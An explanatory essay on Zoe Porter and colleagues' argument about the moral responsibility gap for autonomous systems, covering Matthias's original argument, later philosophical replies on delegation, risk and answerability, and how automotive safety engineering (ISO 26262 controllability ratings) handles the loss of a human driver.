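# Zoe Porter on the moral responsibility gap and the increasing autonomy of systems

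## Matthias's responsibility gap and the argument of the 2018 paper

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions of moral responsibility for it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He had in mind machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, so that neither maker nor owner can predict what they will do. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) brought the idea to safety engineers in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*. They argued that as systems become more autonomous, the engineers who build them and the people who use them become, at least at first sight, less responsible for what the systems do.

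In this debate, an autonomous system is a machine that makes decisions without direct human control. It usually does so through machine learning, in which a program extracts its rules from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Self-driving cars are the standard example.

Zoe Porter and three colleagues published the seven-page paper in the proceedings of the first international workshop on AI safety engineering, held in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018. Porter, a philosopher, and Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer, were at the University of York. Helen Monkhouse was at HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering and testing company, and John Bragg was at the missile maker MBDA UK. The paper's case rests on a conceptual argument and a description of how safety engineers work, and it includes no experiment or accident study.

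### What moral responsibility requires

A person is morally responsible for something when they are answerable for it in a way that can make praise or blame fitting. Causing it is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but that does not settle whether anyone should blame them.

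Philosophers usually add two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition requires that the person had enough control over what happened. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what could follow. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who in the *Nicomachean Ethics* classed acts as involuntary, and so pardonable, when they are done under compulsion or because of ignorance.

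The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a case. John, who works at a fitness centre, presses a button on the wall that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance seems to excuse him. But if a sign above the button warned that it starts the treadmill and John never bothered to read it, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers think it no longer excuses him. Aristotle made the same exception for drunkenness and carelessness, because people have the power to stay sober and take care. Porter and her co-authors also accept this exception, so a responsibility gap can arise only where people took reasonable care and harm happened anyway.

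Responsibility can also be prospective or retrospective. Prospective responsibility is a duty to bring something about, such as the safety of a vehicle not yet on the road. Retrospective responsibility is answerability for what has already happened, such as a crash. The two are connected, since someone who neglects the duty may well have to answer for the crash, but an engineer can do everything her role demands and her system can still injure someone. The 2018 paper mostly concerns retrospective responsibility.

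Another difficulty, which predates machine learning, is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this "problem of many hands" in 1980, with public officials in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses over two years in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a poor interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a weak response to accident reports all played a part, and any one of them might have been harmless without the others.

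In her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) distinguishes several possible problems in such cases. One is that outsiders cannot find out who contributed what, in which case responsibility is hidden but still exists. Another is that the contributions are too entangled to separate. Porter thinks this matters little, because a person can be responsible while being only one causal factor among many. The harder possibility is that no individual knew enough or controlled enough, even though the group as a whole did. She replies that members who share a project can each bear a share of the responsibility, and that a corporation understands nothing beyond what the people in it understand.

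Matthias's responsibility gap would arise even if one careful programmer built the whole machine alone. This distinguishes it from the problem of many hands, which requires many contributors, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what happens if a machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if a flaw makes it depart from the specification. The operating manual sets out how the device will respond to each action, so the operator can handle it predictably and according to her own decisions. Matthias argues that the manual thereby transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, and responsibility along with it. The manual need not be written down. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible. If the candle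 explodes, its maker is responsible, because candles don't ordinarily explode.

Another case concerns a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a NASA technician steers it from Earth. Radio signals take 20 minutes to travel between the planets, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias holds nobody responsible. He treats it as an accident and says society as a whole bears the loss.

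In the second version, the vehicle steers itself and learns. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain and an estimate of how easy the crossing was. When the camera later records a similar image, the control program uses the stored estimate to predict the difficulty ahead and, if necessary, to plan a way round. The vehicle again falls into a hole. The technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable, since ground that looks similar is generally similar to drive on, and that it was correctly implemented. He can add that the fatal decision relied on data the vehicle gathered on Mars, which were not part of the program he wrote.

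The manual fails here for a simple reason. It can transfer control only by stating what the machine will do, and nobody can write that down for a machine whose rules change in use. So the operator never receives the control that would make her responsible, and the manufacturer no longer has it to give. Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them, and he names it: "These cases constitute what we will call the responsibility gap." (The 2018 paper misquotes this sentence, with "responsibility problem" at the end. Porter's thesis has it right.)

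Much of the rest of his paper explains how programmers lose control by degrees:

- In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement and can inspect and correct each one.
- In an expert system, the programmer gives up control over the order of execution, but the knowledge still consists of readable rules.
- A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, and its maker can only infer the contents by testing.
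- Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error in the place where people use it, so some mistakes are part of how it works and not defects that somebody failed to remove.
- In genetic programming, a simulated evolution produces the program itself.

Matthias adds that people often cannot supervise such machines, because they are too fast or have more information than the supervisor, and that society will not give up the machines.

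The Mars example is clear but proves less than it seems to, because Matthias already accepts that the remote-controlled vehicle can be lost with nobody to blame. On his account, the new problem is that learning machines make such cases more common while society comes to depend on the machines. Nobody gets hurt on Mars either, so his robot dog example is more troubling. An advanced version of Sony's AIBO learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops round the apartment and injures a small child. It is much harder to write that off as an accident whose loss everyone shares.

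Matthias's argument also depends heavily on learning *in use*, so only part of it applies to a neural network that stops learning before sale. Such a network is still opaque to its maker, but its rules no longer change, and the manufacturer can test the same system that customers will get.

### What Porter and her co-authors add

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument of Porter and colleagues runs roughly as follows:

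1. A person is morally responsible for an event only if they had some control over it and acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance (negligent ignorance is no excuse).
2. Anyone who delegates a task gives up some control, because the delegate may act against their wishes or expectations.
3. Engineers of conventional systems nonetheless keep substantial control over what a system does and a good understanding of how it does it.
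4. When the delegate is an autonomous system, engineers and users lose a good part of both.
5. So, prima facie, the increasing autonomy of systems reduces the extent to which engineers and users are morally responsible for what the systems do.

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about engineering practice, so they have to be judged by evidence from that field. The argument also has a logical flaw. Premise 1 is that there is no responsibility without *some* control, but the conclusion is about degrees of responsibility. Reaching it requires a further premise, that responsibility shrinks as control shrinks, which the four authors never defend. That premise may be true, but it is not obvious. Porter, who had come to reject the inference to a gap by 2021, denies in her thesis that degrees of moral responsibility follow degrees of causal weight. For example, parents can be responsible for the results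 of a young child's mischief, even though the child was the main cause.

The 2018 paper also uses the word "gap" differently from Matthias, for whom it means a case in which nobody is responsible. In the paper, every act of delegation, even to another person, opens some gap, and autonomy makes it substantially wider. Such a gap can grow a good deal and still leave somebody answerable.

The paper's main addition is to divide the gap into two dimensions. The causal dimension is a loss of control over the "what" of a system's behaviour, and the epistemic dimension is a loss of control over the "how". In the paper's example of an autonomous car that overtakes, the causal dimension covers developing the car's ability to overtake. The epistemic dimension covers understanding how the car will use that ability, such as which gap in the oncoming traffic it will accept or what it will do when the car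 in front speeds up.

On the causal side, Porter and her co-authors stay close to Matthias, who also describes programmers losing influence over the finished product. They add that many hands, and the distance in time and place between design and use, limited engineers' responsibility even before systems became autonomous. They also consider users and the wider society, from whom a system may learn unsafe behaviour. They depart further from Matthias on the epistemic side. He treats the opacity of neural networks mainly as a reason why programmers lack control, whereas they ask separately how far engineers and users could reasonably be expected to know, or at least try to find out, how a system behaves. This brings negligence back into consideration, along with prospective duties. They suggest, for instance, that engineers and users both have some duty to see that a system learns from exemplary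 data. If inexplicable harm still follows, they think a gap remains.

The authors call the epistemic dimension more problematic than the causal one. They grant that engineers still determine what an autonomous system can do and what people can use it for; causal control weakens only when the system's own learning changes those capabilities. If the overtaking car stops learning before it reaches the road, its engineers keep control over the "what" and lose only some control over the "how". The authors also admit that engineers find it hard to draw the line between "what" and "how", and that the line blurs further when a system learns new behaviour.

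Porter and her co-authors qualify their conclusion in several ways. "Prima facie" means that the conclusion holds unless some further consideration defeats it, so an argument that traces responsibility back to people by another route would not contradict the paper. The conclusion also depends on a conception of responsibility that presupposes control. They mention Peter Strawson's rival approach, which in 1962 located responsibility in attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, but they do not build on it. They discuss only human responsibility and leave aside whether a machine could ever be responsible. They make no claim about the law, beyond noting that criminal liability overlaps with moral responsibility more than civil liability does, since civil courts can find people liable without fault. Matthias, by contrast, mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together and calls for changes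 in legislation.

### Understanding a system and foreseeing a harm

Most of the argument rests on the epistemic dimension, which covers two different things. One is understanding the mechanism, or being able to explain how a system gets from input to output. The other is foreseeing what the system will do and whom it might hurt. Porter and her co-authors move freely between the two, but the knowledge condition mainly concerns foresight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy: what they are doing, its moral significance, its possible consequences and the alternatives. The list does not include how the equipment works. John needs to know that the button starts the treadmill and that Mary is standing there, but he does not need to know how the motor works.

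Each kind of knowledge can occur without the other. Suppose a diagnostic program is completely opaque, but tests have established how often it misses a disease. People know that it will miss some cases, even though nobody can explain any particular miss. In her thesis, Porter counts harms within such known error rates as foreseen. She also describes the reverse case, in which an autonomous missile destroys a munitions factory exactly as its operators expect, but the debris contaminates the only clean water of a village below, which they did not foresee.

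Opacity alone does not show that anyone fails the knowledge condition, but it matters indirectly. People find it harder to predict a system they cannot interpret, and a user who cannot tell what the system is doing will not know when to step in. How much foresight people lose depends on the system and on how well its makers have tested it.

The size of the epistemic gap also depends on how much foresight responsibility requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a teacher who skips her preparation and then gives a student a wrong answer. She could not have foreseen that particular question, but she could have foreseen that she might mislead the class. Many philosophers think this general foresight is enough, while others require that she could have foreseen the specific result. Some also require that she actually foresaw it,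 not just that she could have. Similarly, the overtaking car's engineers cannot foresee this collision on this road, but they can surely foresee that some overtaking manoeuvres will end in collisions. If being able to foresee this general risk is enough, they meet the knowledge condition and most of the epistemic gap closes, but the gap stays open if responsibility requires more.

The 2018 paper does not choose between these views, but Matthias in effect does, in a footnote about lifts that learn a building's traffic patterns. He writes that knowing that 97% of them run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. But the makers of conventional machines can't offer a guarantee either, and Matthias concedes in another footnote that any machine can fail.

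## Philosophical arguments on whether lost control removes responsibility

Porter lists the 2018 paper among the earlier work behind her 2021 thesis, which she says develops her position. She still accepts that people sometimes lack control over an autonomous system and could not have known what it would do, but she now denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

In one of Porter's examples, a self-driving car is taking a woman called Jacinta to the supermarket. To avoid a traffic jam, it turns down a street beside a park, where trees cast striped shadows across the road. A small child runs out from behind some parked cars, and in this light the sensors miss the child for a few seconds. The car then signals Jacinta to take over, but she has too little time, and it hits and injures the child. Porter is interested in cases where nobody foresaw the harm or was negligent in failing to foresee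 it.

### How much control people keep

By definition, a person loses direct control of a task when a machine takes it over, so Porter looks at indirect control, using an analysis by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They distinguish regulative control, the ability to make things happen differently, from guidance control, which a person has when what happens comes from her own reasoning and responds to her reasons. A man who chooses to stay in a room, unaware that the door is locked, has guidance control over staying there but no regulative control.

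Guidance control includes "ownership" of what the system does, which Porter thinks users and developers always have. Jacinta's decision put the car on the road, and the engineers' decisions shaped how it drives.

Responsiveness to human reasons is less secure, because a learning system may act on features of its data that no person would count as a reason. In another of Porter's examples, a care-home robot that helps residents stand up wrenches the shoulders and wrists of a resident, Tom, because he expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. No carer would treat the lawnmower as a reason to pull harder, and the designers never intended the robot to do so. Porter says that in such cases of emergent behaviour the system no longer responds to human reasons. She says much the same of some genuine accidents, in which the system behaves as expected but something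 in its surroundings makes that behaviour harmful. An engineer's honest mistake is different, because the machine is still responding to her reasoning, even though that reasoning is wrong.

A person may be able to intervene only in principle. Jacinta, for example, could take the wheel, but not in the seconds she has. Porter notes that the philosophers Ezio Di Nucci and Sven Nyholm think regulative control is enough for responsibility, so losing guidance control doesn't matter. She replies that in some foreseeable cases people have neither kind at the critical moment, at least not in any useful form. That seems right, but it means she accepts the premise that people lack control, at least for some harms, and has to dispute the inference that they therefore aren't responsible.

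### The argument from delegation

Porter uses drunk driving to argue that losing control need not remove responsibility. At the moment of the crash, a drunk driver can't properly control his actions or grasp what he is doing. But nobody accepts his condition as an excuse, because he chose to drink and then to drive. In what philosophers call tracing, responsibility for the crash goes back to an earlier decision, made while the driver still had control and knowledge. According to Porter, the people who build and use autonomous systems likewise cause their own later loss of control, or go ahead knowing that it will happen.

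She then argues that the earlier decision is a decision to delegate. A washing machine also runs without supervision, but people have decided in advance what it will do. The instructions given to a learning system leave much of its behaviour open, so the system takes over work that would require judgement if a person did it. Porter thinks this counts as delegation, even if the machine has no mind and makes no decisions in the full human sense.

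People make the decision to delegate at three levels:

- The user, such as Jacinta, hands over the task.
- The regulator approves the system for that task and decides how much risk is acceptable.
- The developer "binds" the system by setting its goals, choosing its training data, testing it and confirming that it is fit to replace a human.

Porter argues that three features of delegation make these people, whom Porter calls principals, responsible. They start the task (instigation), the machine does it in a person's place (substitution), and they give it approval to do so (authorisation). Instigation alone is not enough, since someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. Substitution and authorisation supply the missing grounds for responsibility through an idea that goes back to Thomas Hobbes, that a representative acts in someone else's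 name and so the representative's actions count as that person's own. Porter concludes that any harm the system causes is as attributable to each principal (S) "as if S had acted personally".

Attributable here means that the principals are open to moral appraisal and can be asked to justify their decision, but not necessarily that they deserve blame. A human delegate who deliberately exceeds her instructions shares the responsibility. Porter thinks that today's machines cannot share responsibility, though she allows that some future machine might.

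The comparison with drunk driving is weaker than it looks. Unlike a drunk driver, Jacinta did nothing obviously wrong by using an approved car, but Porter can set that aside because attributability does not require wrongdoing. Knowledge is a bigger problem, because tracing moves the inquiry back to an earlier decision, and somebody must have known enough at that point. If the engineers could foresee that their car would sometimes miss a child, many philosophers would say this general foresight meets the knowledge condition without any special exception. If they could not foresee even that, it is hard to see how tracing makes them responsible.

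### Who deserves blame for the child's injury

Porter has a separate test for blame. A principal is to blame for a harm, even one that nobody foresaw, unless she meets three requirements. She must not have been negligent. The risk assessment must have covered moral questions, such as whether the people exposed to the risk also benefit and whether they can refuse it. And the purpose of delegating must justify the risk.

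At the first level, Jacinta used the car where regulators had approved it. She was not watching the road closely, but Porter thinks this may be tolerable because people find it hard to supervise a machine for long. The moral assessment of the risk is mainly the regulators' job. The remaining consideration is why she used the car. She is partly to blame for the injury if she was on a "vanity trip in a shiny new toy", but may not be if she chose the car because it pollutes less or drives more safely.

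The regulators would be negligent if they had knowingly set inaccurate risk thresholds. If they had not, Porter would ask what the street's residents get in return for the risk, such as cleaner air and fewer accidents, and whether they could avoid it. Regulators who approved the cars to show off Britain's technology would be to blame.

Porter says that dappled sunlight "is not a rare phenomenon" and that the engineers' hazard analysis should have caught the problem. If so, they were negligent, and there is no responsibility gap on any account. To restore the hard case, she has to suppose that this particular light had some freak feature that rigorous testing missed. The engineers are then blameless only if they had weighed the risk to pedestrians and were building the car for a good enough purpose, such as reducing deaths, rather than to sell as many cheap units as possible.

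So people can be responsible for a harm without deserving blame for it. If everybody at all three levels acted carefully and for good reasons, nobody deserves blame for the child's injury, though all of them must still answer for it. Porter writes that "gaps in blame do not entail gaps in responsibility." Someone who takes the gap to mean that nobody is to *blame* could accept nearly all of this and say that she has conceded that the gap exists in the best-run projects.

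### Porter's replies to objections

One objection is that appealing to delegation is unnecessary, since the makers and users of any tool already answer for it. Porter replies that this view can explain why toolmakers and users have certain roles, but not why they *deserve* to be held responsible for a harm they could not foresee. She thinks substitution explains this, because when a machine stands in for the principal, its act counts as the principal's own.

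This reply doesn't work as it stands. Suppose Jacinta had been driving carefully herself and had hit a child she could not have seen in time. Under the usual conditions for responsibility, her blameless ignorance would excuse her. If we treat the car's act as her own, she is in the same position as that careful driver, and so is not responsible either. Porter could say that the careful driver is also answerable because she chose to drive, knowing that driving is dangerous, but then her responsibility comes from choosing to run a risk, and delegation adds little.

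Another objection is that the account spreads responsibility over too many people. The fault might lie in a semiconductor made years earlier by people who had never heard of the car. Porter responds by limiting principals to those who make the final relevant decision at each level, and she suggests requiring them to name themselves and document their reasons. This is a good practical proposal, since an injured child's parents would know whom to ask. But the engineer whose design choice mattered most may not count as a principal, while the person who signs off the system does.

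Porter spends longest on the objection that her account is too demanding. Her defence is convincing for attributability, because it is fair to ask people who decide to put autonomous systems among the public to explain that decision. A weaker rule would also encourage "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to avoid accounting for bad outcomes.

Her defence of the strict test for blame is less successful. She argues that the risks are special because a machine causes the harm, may behave in surprising ways and leaves people little control, and because it can cause harms that a human doing the same job would not. One objection is that nobody could then impose even a small risk without a moral justification. She replies that every system of a type may share the same flaw, which multiplies the risk across many people. But enormous numbers of careful human drivers also put pedestrians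 at risk for purposes as ordinary as buying groceries, and few people think each driver is to blame for an unavoidable accident. Under the test, Jacinta could even be to blame for choosing a car that drives more safely than she does, if she chose it for convenience. That depends on whether the purpose that matters is the good the car actually serves or her reason for choosing it, and Porter switches between the two.

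### Control over the risk

After Matthias, the best-known defence of the position Porter opposes is Robert Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007), which concerns autonomous weapons. As she reports it, Sparrow rules out the candidates for responsibility one at a time. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. The programmer and the commander are excused because neither the program nor the order fully determines what the weapon does. Porter objects that the machine Sparrow imagines has such a rich mental life that it would seem as responsible as a human soldier. She also finds a tension in his argument, since he admits that whoever sends the weapon into action accepts the risk that it will go wrong.

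Johannes Himmelreich made the same point in 2019. According to Porter, he argues that a commander who has no control over the harm still controls the *risk* of it, because the weapon attacks if she gives the order and not otherwise. On his view, that control is enough to open her to moral appraisal when the attack goes wrong.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, supports this approach with the case of a driver who knows he has epilepsy but sets out anyway, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he knew about the risk, weighed it and decided to drive. The chapter likewise treats the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car as candidates for punishment. They cannot predict a particular accident, but they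 know, or should know, what kinds of accident can happen.

This case is a good counterexample to the claim that a person must have control at the moment of harm to be responsible for it, but it is a weaker comparison with Jacinta's. Many people would call it reckless to drive with a known risk of seizures, and that judgement may partly explain why they hold the driver responsible. A closer comparison would be a patient whose doctor and licensing authority had both declared him safe to drive, and his responsibility is much less clear.

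The argument from risk also raises a question about luck. Two commanders may send out identical weapons on the same information, and only one weapon kills civilians. Both controlled the same risk, so it is not obvious why one should answer for deaths and the other for nothing. Porter, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, replies in a footnote that the unlucky commander is blameworthy for more things but is not *more* blameworthy. This answer is defensible, though it places most of the moral weight on the decision and little on the harm.

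The chapter concedes that a responsibility gap may remain where the consequences are unforeseeable. Because it requires foresight only of the kind of accident, the gap covers only harms of a wholly unexpected kind. Tom's injury might be one, but a car hitting a child is not. The chapter adds that even a real gap need not be a moral disaster, because engineers can repair the system to prevent a repetition, and a community can honour the dead without finding a culprit, as it does at a funeral. This may be little comfort to a family that wants to know why the system was used at all.

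### Several gaps, or too many responsible people

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsibility". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the problem into four:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody deserves blame, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. This is Matthias's gap.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, people cannot explain their actions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
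- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies, for example because private contractors run the software that allocates welfare benefits.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Learning machines are only one cause of responsibility gaps. Large organisations, commercial secrecy and poor training can produce the same gaps with simpler technology. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore reject what they call fatalism, the view of Matthias and Sparrow that the problem is new and intractable. They also reject deflationism, which they find in a 2016 paper by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Simpson and Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all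 reasonable precautions. On this view, the same applies to AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that people know what reasonable precautions are for bridges but still dispute what they are for AI. The reply is fair, but it also suggests that some culpability gaps are temporary, because once a profession agrees on what careful work requires, those who fall short of it lose their excuse.

The moral accountability gap is a particular problem for Porter because she holds that the principals owe an answer, yet if the system is opaque they may have little to say about why it failed. Kiener sets a less demanding standard in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). On his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type. He calls this strict moral answerability, and his model is Bernard Williams's example of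 a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck.

Kiener's argument draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason still applies after someone fails to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, the lorry driver took precautions to prevent a death and they failed, so he now has to do the next best thing. If he shrugged and called it bad luck, he would show disrespect to the child's family and add to the harm. To avoid that, he must acknowledge his part, explain his side of what happened and assure them that he took care. A short answer may be enough, so an engineer can give one without being able to explain a neural network.

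This produces what Kiener calls an abundance of responsibility in AI cases. In one of his examples, an engineer named Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it. Adding testers, designers and regulators does not reduce anyone's answerability, though it may affect how strongly each is obliged to answer. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is dealing in practice with so many answerable people.

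Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof, and there is a rival explanation. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, so he denies that the lorry driver is answerable for the death. Someone who agrees with Shoemaker can still think that the driver owes the family sympathy and an honest account simply because he was involved. Kiener and Matthias hardly disagree. Kiener argues for a duty to answer that does not require fault, whereas Matthias asked whom it would be just to blame or hold liable, and Carol and Dan may both be blameless.

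### The 2025 framework and the exception for delegation

Porter returned to these distinctions with seven co-authors from computer science, law and philosophy. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, set out four senses in which someone can be responsible:

- Causal responsibility means being a cause of what happened.
- Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position.
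- Legal liability means being open to punishment or to a claim for compensation.
- Moral responsibility divides into attributability (being the author of an event) and accountability (deserving resentment or blame for it).

Attributability requires that the person was a cause of the event, that she could in practice have chosen not to be (a version of the usual control condition), and that she could reasonably have foreseen the consequences (a version of the usual knowledge condition). Accountability requires all of this and also that she failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care or respect.

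The authors apply the conditions to an imaginary collision at sea. A crewless ship loses its connection to the operator on shore and switches to autonomous mode. Salt has built up on its badly maintained cameras, so the collision-avoidance system fails to identify another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die. The operator's failure to send a signal is not attributable to him because he could not send one, though he may have been able to raise an alarm. The shipowner could have had the cameras cleaned and probably foresaw the danger. The authors leave open whether the manufacturer could have foreseen that the system's inevitable errors in classifying obstacles might lead to a fatal collision.

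Porter's thesis attributes harm to the principals despite a loss of control and knowledge, so it seems to contradict these conditions. The control condition is mostly compatible with it, though, because Porter and colleagues apply that condition to choices people made before the voyage. They ask whether the owner could have chosen better maintenance and whether the manufacturer could have chosen not to declare the system safe. The thesis also bases responsibility on earlier choices, so nobody needs to have controlled the ship in the final minutes.

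For knowledge, the conflict is real. In the thesis, a harm is attributable to the principals whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. In the 2025 framework, a harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen is attributable to nobody, and the authors make no exception for delegation. The two can be reconciled if foresight of a general kind of harm is enough, as the question about the manufacturer suggests. But on that reading the people who launch an autonomous ship or car usually meet the knowledge condition anyway, and the exception that Porter defended in 2021 has little left to do. (The framework is joint work, so it doesn't show that she has abandoned the exception.)

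Porter and her co-authors also write that responsibility must trace back to the people and institutions behind a system, unless it can "simply evaporate". Their own conditions do not guarantee this. If everyone involved in the collision had taken proper care and nobody could have anticipated that kind of failure, no one would meet the knowledge condition. This would leave a responsibility gap of the sort Matthias described, though he expected such gaps to be much more common.

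## Evidence from the safety engineering of automated vehicles

Porter and colleagues claim that engineers lose control and understanding, and they base this claim on a description of how safety engineers work. Automated cars are a good test of that description because engineers have published a lot about how they assess the cars' safety.

### How engineers keep control of a conventional car

The paper describes a sequence of steps and illustrates them with the example of an electronic engine control. The example comes from co-author Monkhouse's doctoral thesis, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022).

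1. Engineers draw a boundary around the system. They list its main parts, its functions and its connections to the rest of the car, so they know what they have to analyse.
2. They look for hazards and rate the risk of each. An engine control might make the car accelerate harder than the driver asked.
3. They define safety functions to reduce those risks. In Monkhouse's example, the car's acceleration must not exceed what the driver demanded by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second. A monitor compares the torque the driver requested with the torque the engine is delivering, and limits or shuts down the engine if the two diverge.
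4. They test the finished system against these requirements.
5. A regulator approves one vehicle as the type for the whole fleet. If the manufacturing process is sound, the thousandth car will behave like the first.

The first four steps give engineers most of their understanding of the system, which lets them explain why it acts as it does and predict what it will do next. The last step gives them a simple form of control, because the company doesn't build the fleet if the first vehicle isn't safe enough.

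Porter and her co-authors admit that this understanding is incomplete. An engineer may misjudge the boundary or fail to imagine a hazard, and the tests that standards prescribe may not cover enough. But they argue that if the system is understandable in principle, the person whose job is to analyse it has a duty to understand it. They accept that engineers may escape responsibility if somebody later alters the system in a way the engineers could not reasonably have foreseen.

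Their description leaves out the driver, who does much to keep the car safe. In Monkhouse's example, engineers set the limit above zero, at a level where a driver can cope by easing off the pedal and braking. The safety of a conventional car therefore depends partly on someone the engineers don't control, so they have to make assumptions about what that person will do.

### Learning on the road and learning before release

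Porter and her co-authors' main worry about machine learning is that individual vehicles may diverge from the approved type. If every car keeps learning from its own journeys, two cars that left the factory identical will behave differently over time, so approval of one is much weaker evidence about the other.

This would be a serious problem for cars whose driving software learns individually, but carmakers don't appear to sell any. Companies generally collect data from their vehicles, train a new version of the software centrally, test it and send it to the fleet. The paper's example of a machine that learns in use is a personalised healthcare system, not a car. So the logic of type approval still works for each version of the software, although someone has to check that each new one is safe, and a flaw in one version may affect thousands of cars at once.

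Central training also weakens the paper's second point, that engineers will find it hard to tell a learning error from a design error. Suppose a car fails to recognise cyclists at dusk. The cause might be a poor choice of network or a shortage of pictures taken at dusk. Engineers need to know which to fix the fault, but the answer hardly affects who is responsible, since the developer chose both the network and the data and could test the result. The distinction would matter much more if the car had learned the fault from its owner's driving.

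The point about emergent behaviour is stronger. A learning system's data may lead it to behave in ways that no designer chose. If engineers stop the learning before release, the car can't learn new behaviour on the road, but it may already have behaviour that nobody has discovered. Engineers have to find that behaviour through testing, which can only sample the situations the car will meet.

The last problem raised in the paper is that safeguards may block safer behaviour. For example, a cap on how much exercise a healthcare system can recommend could rule out advice that would have helped a particular patient. This is a real drawback, but it comes from engineers using their control, so it doesn't show that they have lost it. It does show that they may not know what safe behaviour looks like in situations they did not foresee.

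### When no driver can intervene

The loss of the driver is easier to measure, because ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, has a rating for it. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity of the harm, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous (exposure), and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm (controllability). A table combines the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards that fall below A are classed as QM, which means ordinary quality management is enough.

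*Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road safety regulator, reproduces the table. Level D applies only at the highest severity and exposure, when the hazard is difficult or impossible to control. At the same severity and exposure, the level is C if people can normally control the hazard and B if they can simply control it.

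They applied the method to a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. If the system suddenly cuts out and an attentive driver takes over the steering, the hazard is rated B. If the driver is looking at a phone, or the car has no steering wheel, it is rated D. The fault and the road are the same in both cases, so the rating differs only because a human is less likely to prevent an accident in the second.

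| Fault in the lane-centring system | Driver attentive | Driver unable to step in at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts out unexpectedly | B | D |
| Steers too little to stay in the lane | B | D |
| Steers the car out of its lane | D | D |

In the bottom row, a car that actively steers out of its lane is rated D even with an attentive driver, presumably because the driver may not be able to correct it in time. Carmakers therefore had to deal with some hazards for which they could not rely on the driver long before anyone sold a driverless car.

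A higher level demands more rigorous design, and removing the driver may also require a different kind of system. A conventional system can often respond to a fault by switching off and leaving the driver to control the car. Without a driver, the car has to keep steering after a fault. Brewer and colleagues describe a design in which three controllers compare their outputs and two can override a faulty third.

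Brewer and colleagues also doubt that a driver who is only supervising can be relied on. In simulator experiments, after less than an hour of automated driving, people took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when driving manually. Other studies suggest that drivers need about ten seconds to return their attention to the road. Brewer and colleagues therefore treat inattention as misuse that a carmaker should foresee. They draw a comparison with train drivers, who must press a button at intervals to prove they are awake, and some of whom learn to do so in a light sleep.

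ISO 26262 gave them no clear guidance on rating controllability in highly automated cars, so they assumed the worst. Monkhouse explains that controllability ratings rely heavily on expert judgement, which was workable while cars changed slowly and their controls stayed much the same for a century. The experts assumed that the driver was always in charge and aware of the surroundings, and that a faulty system could safely shut down. Automation undermines all of these assumptions. *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that a part may conform to the standard only because its original rating assumed that a human driver would deal with its failures. A company that puts the part in a driverless car has to rate it again.

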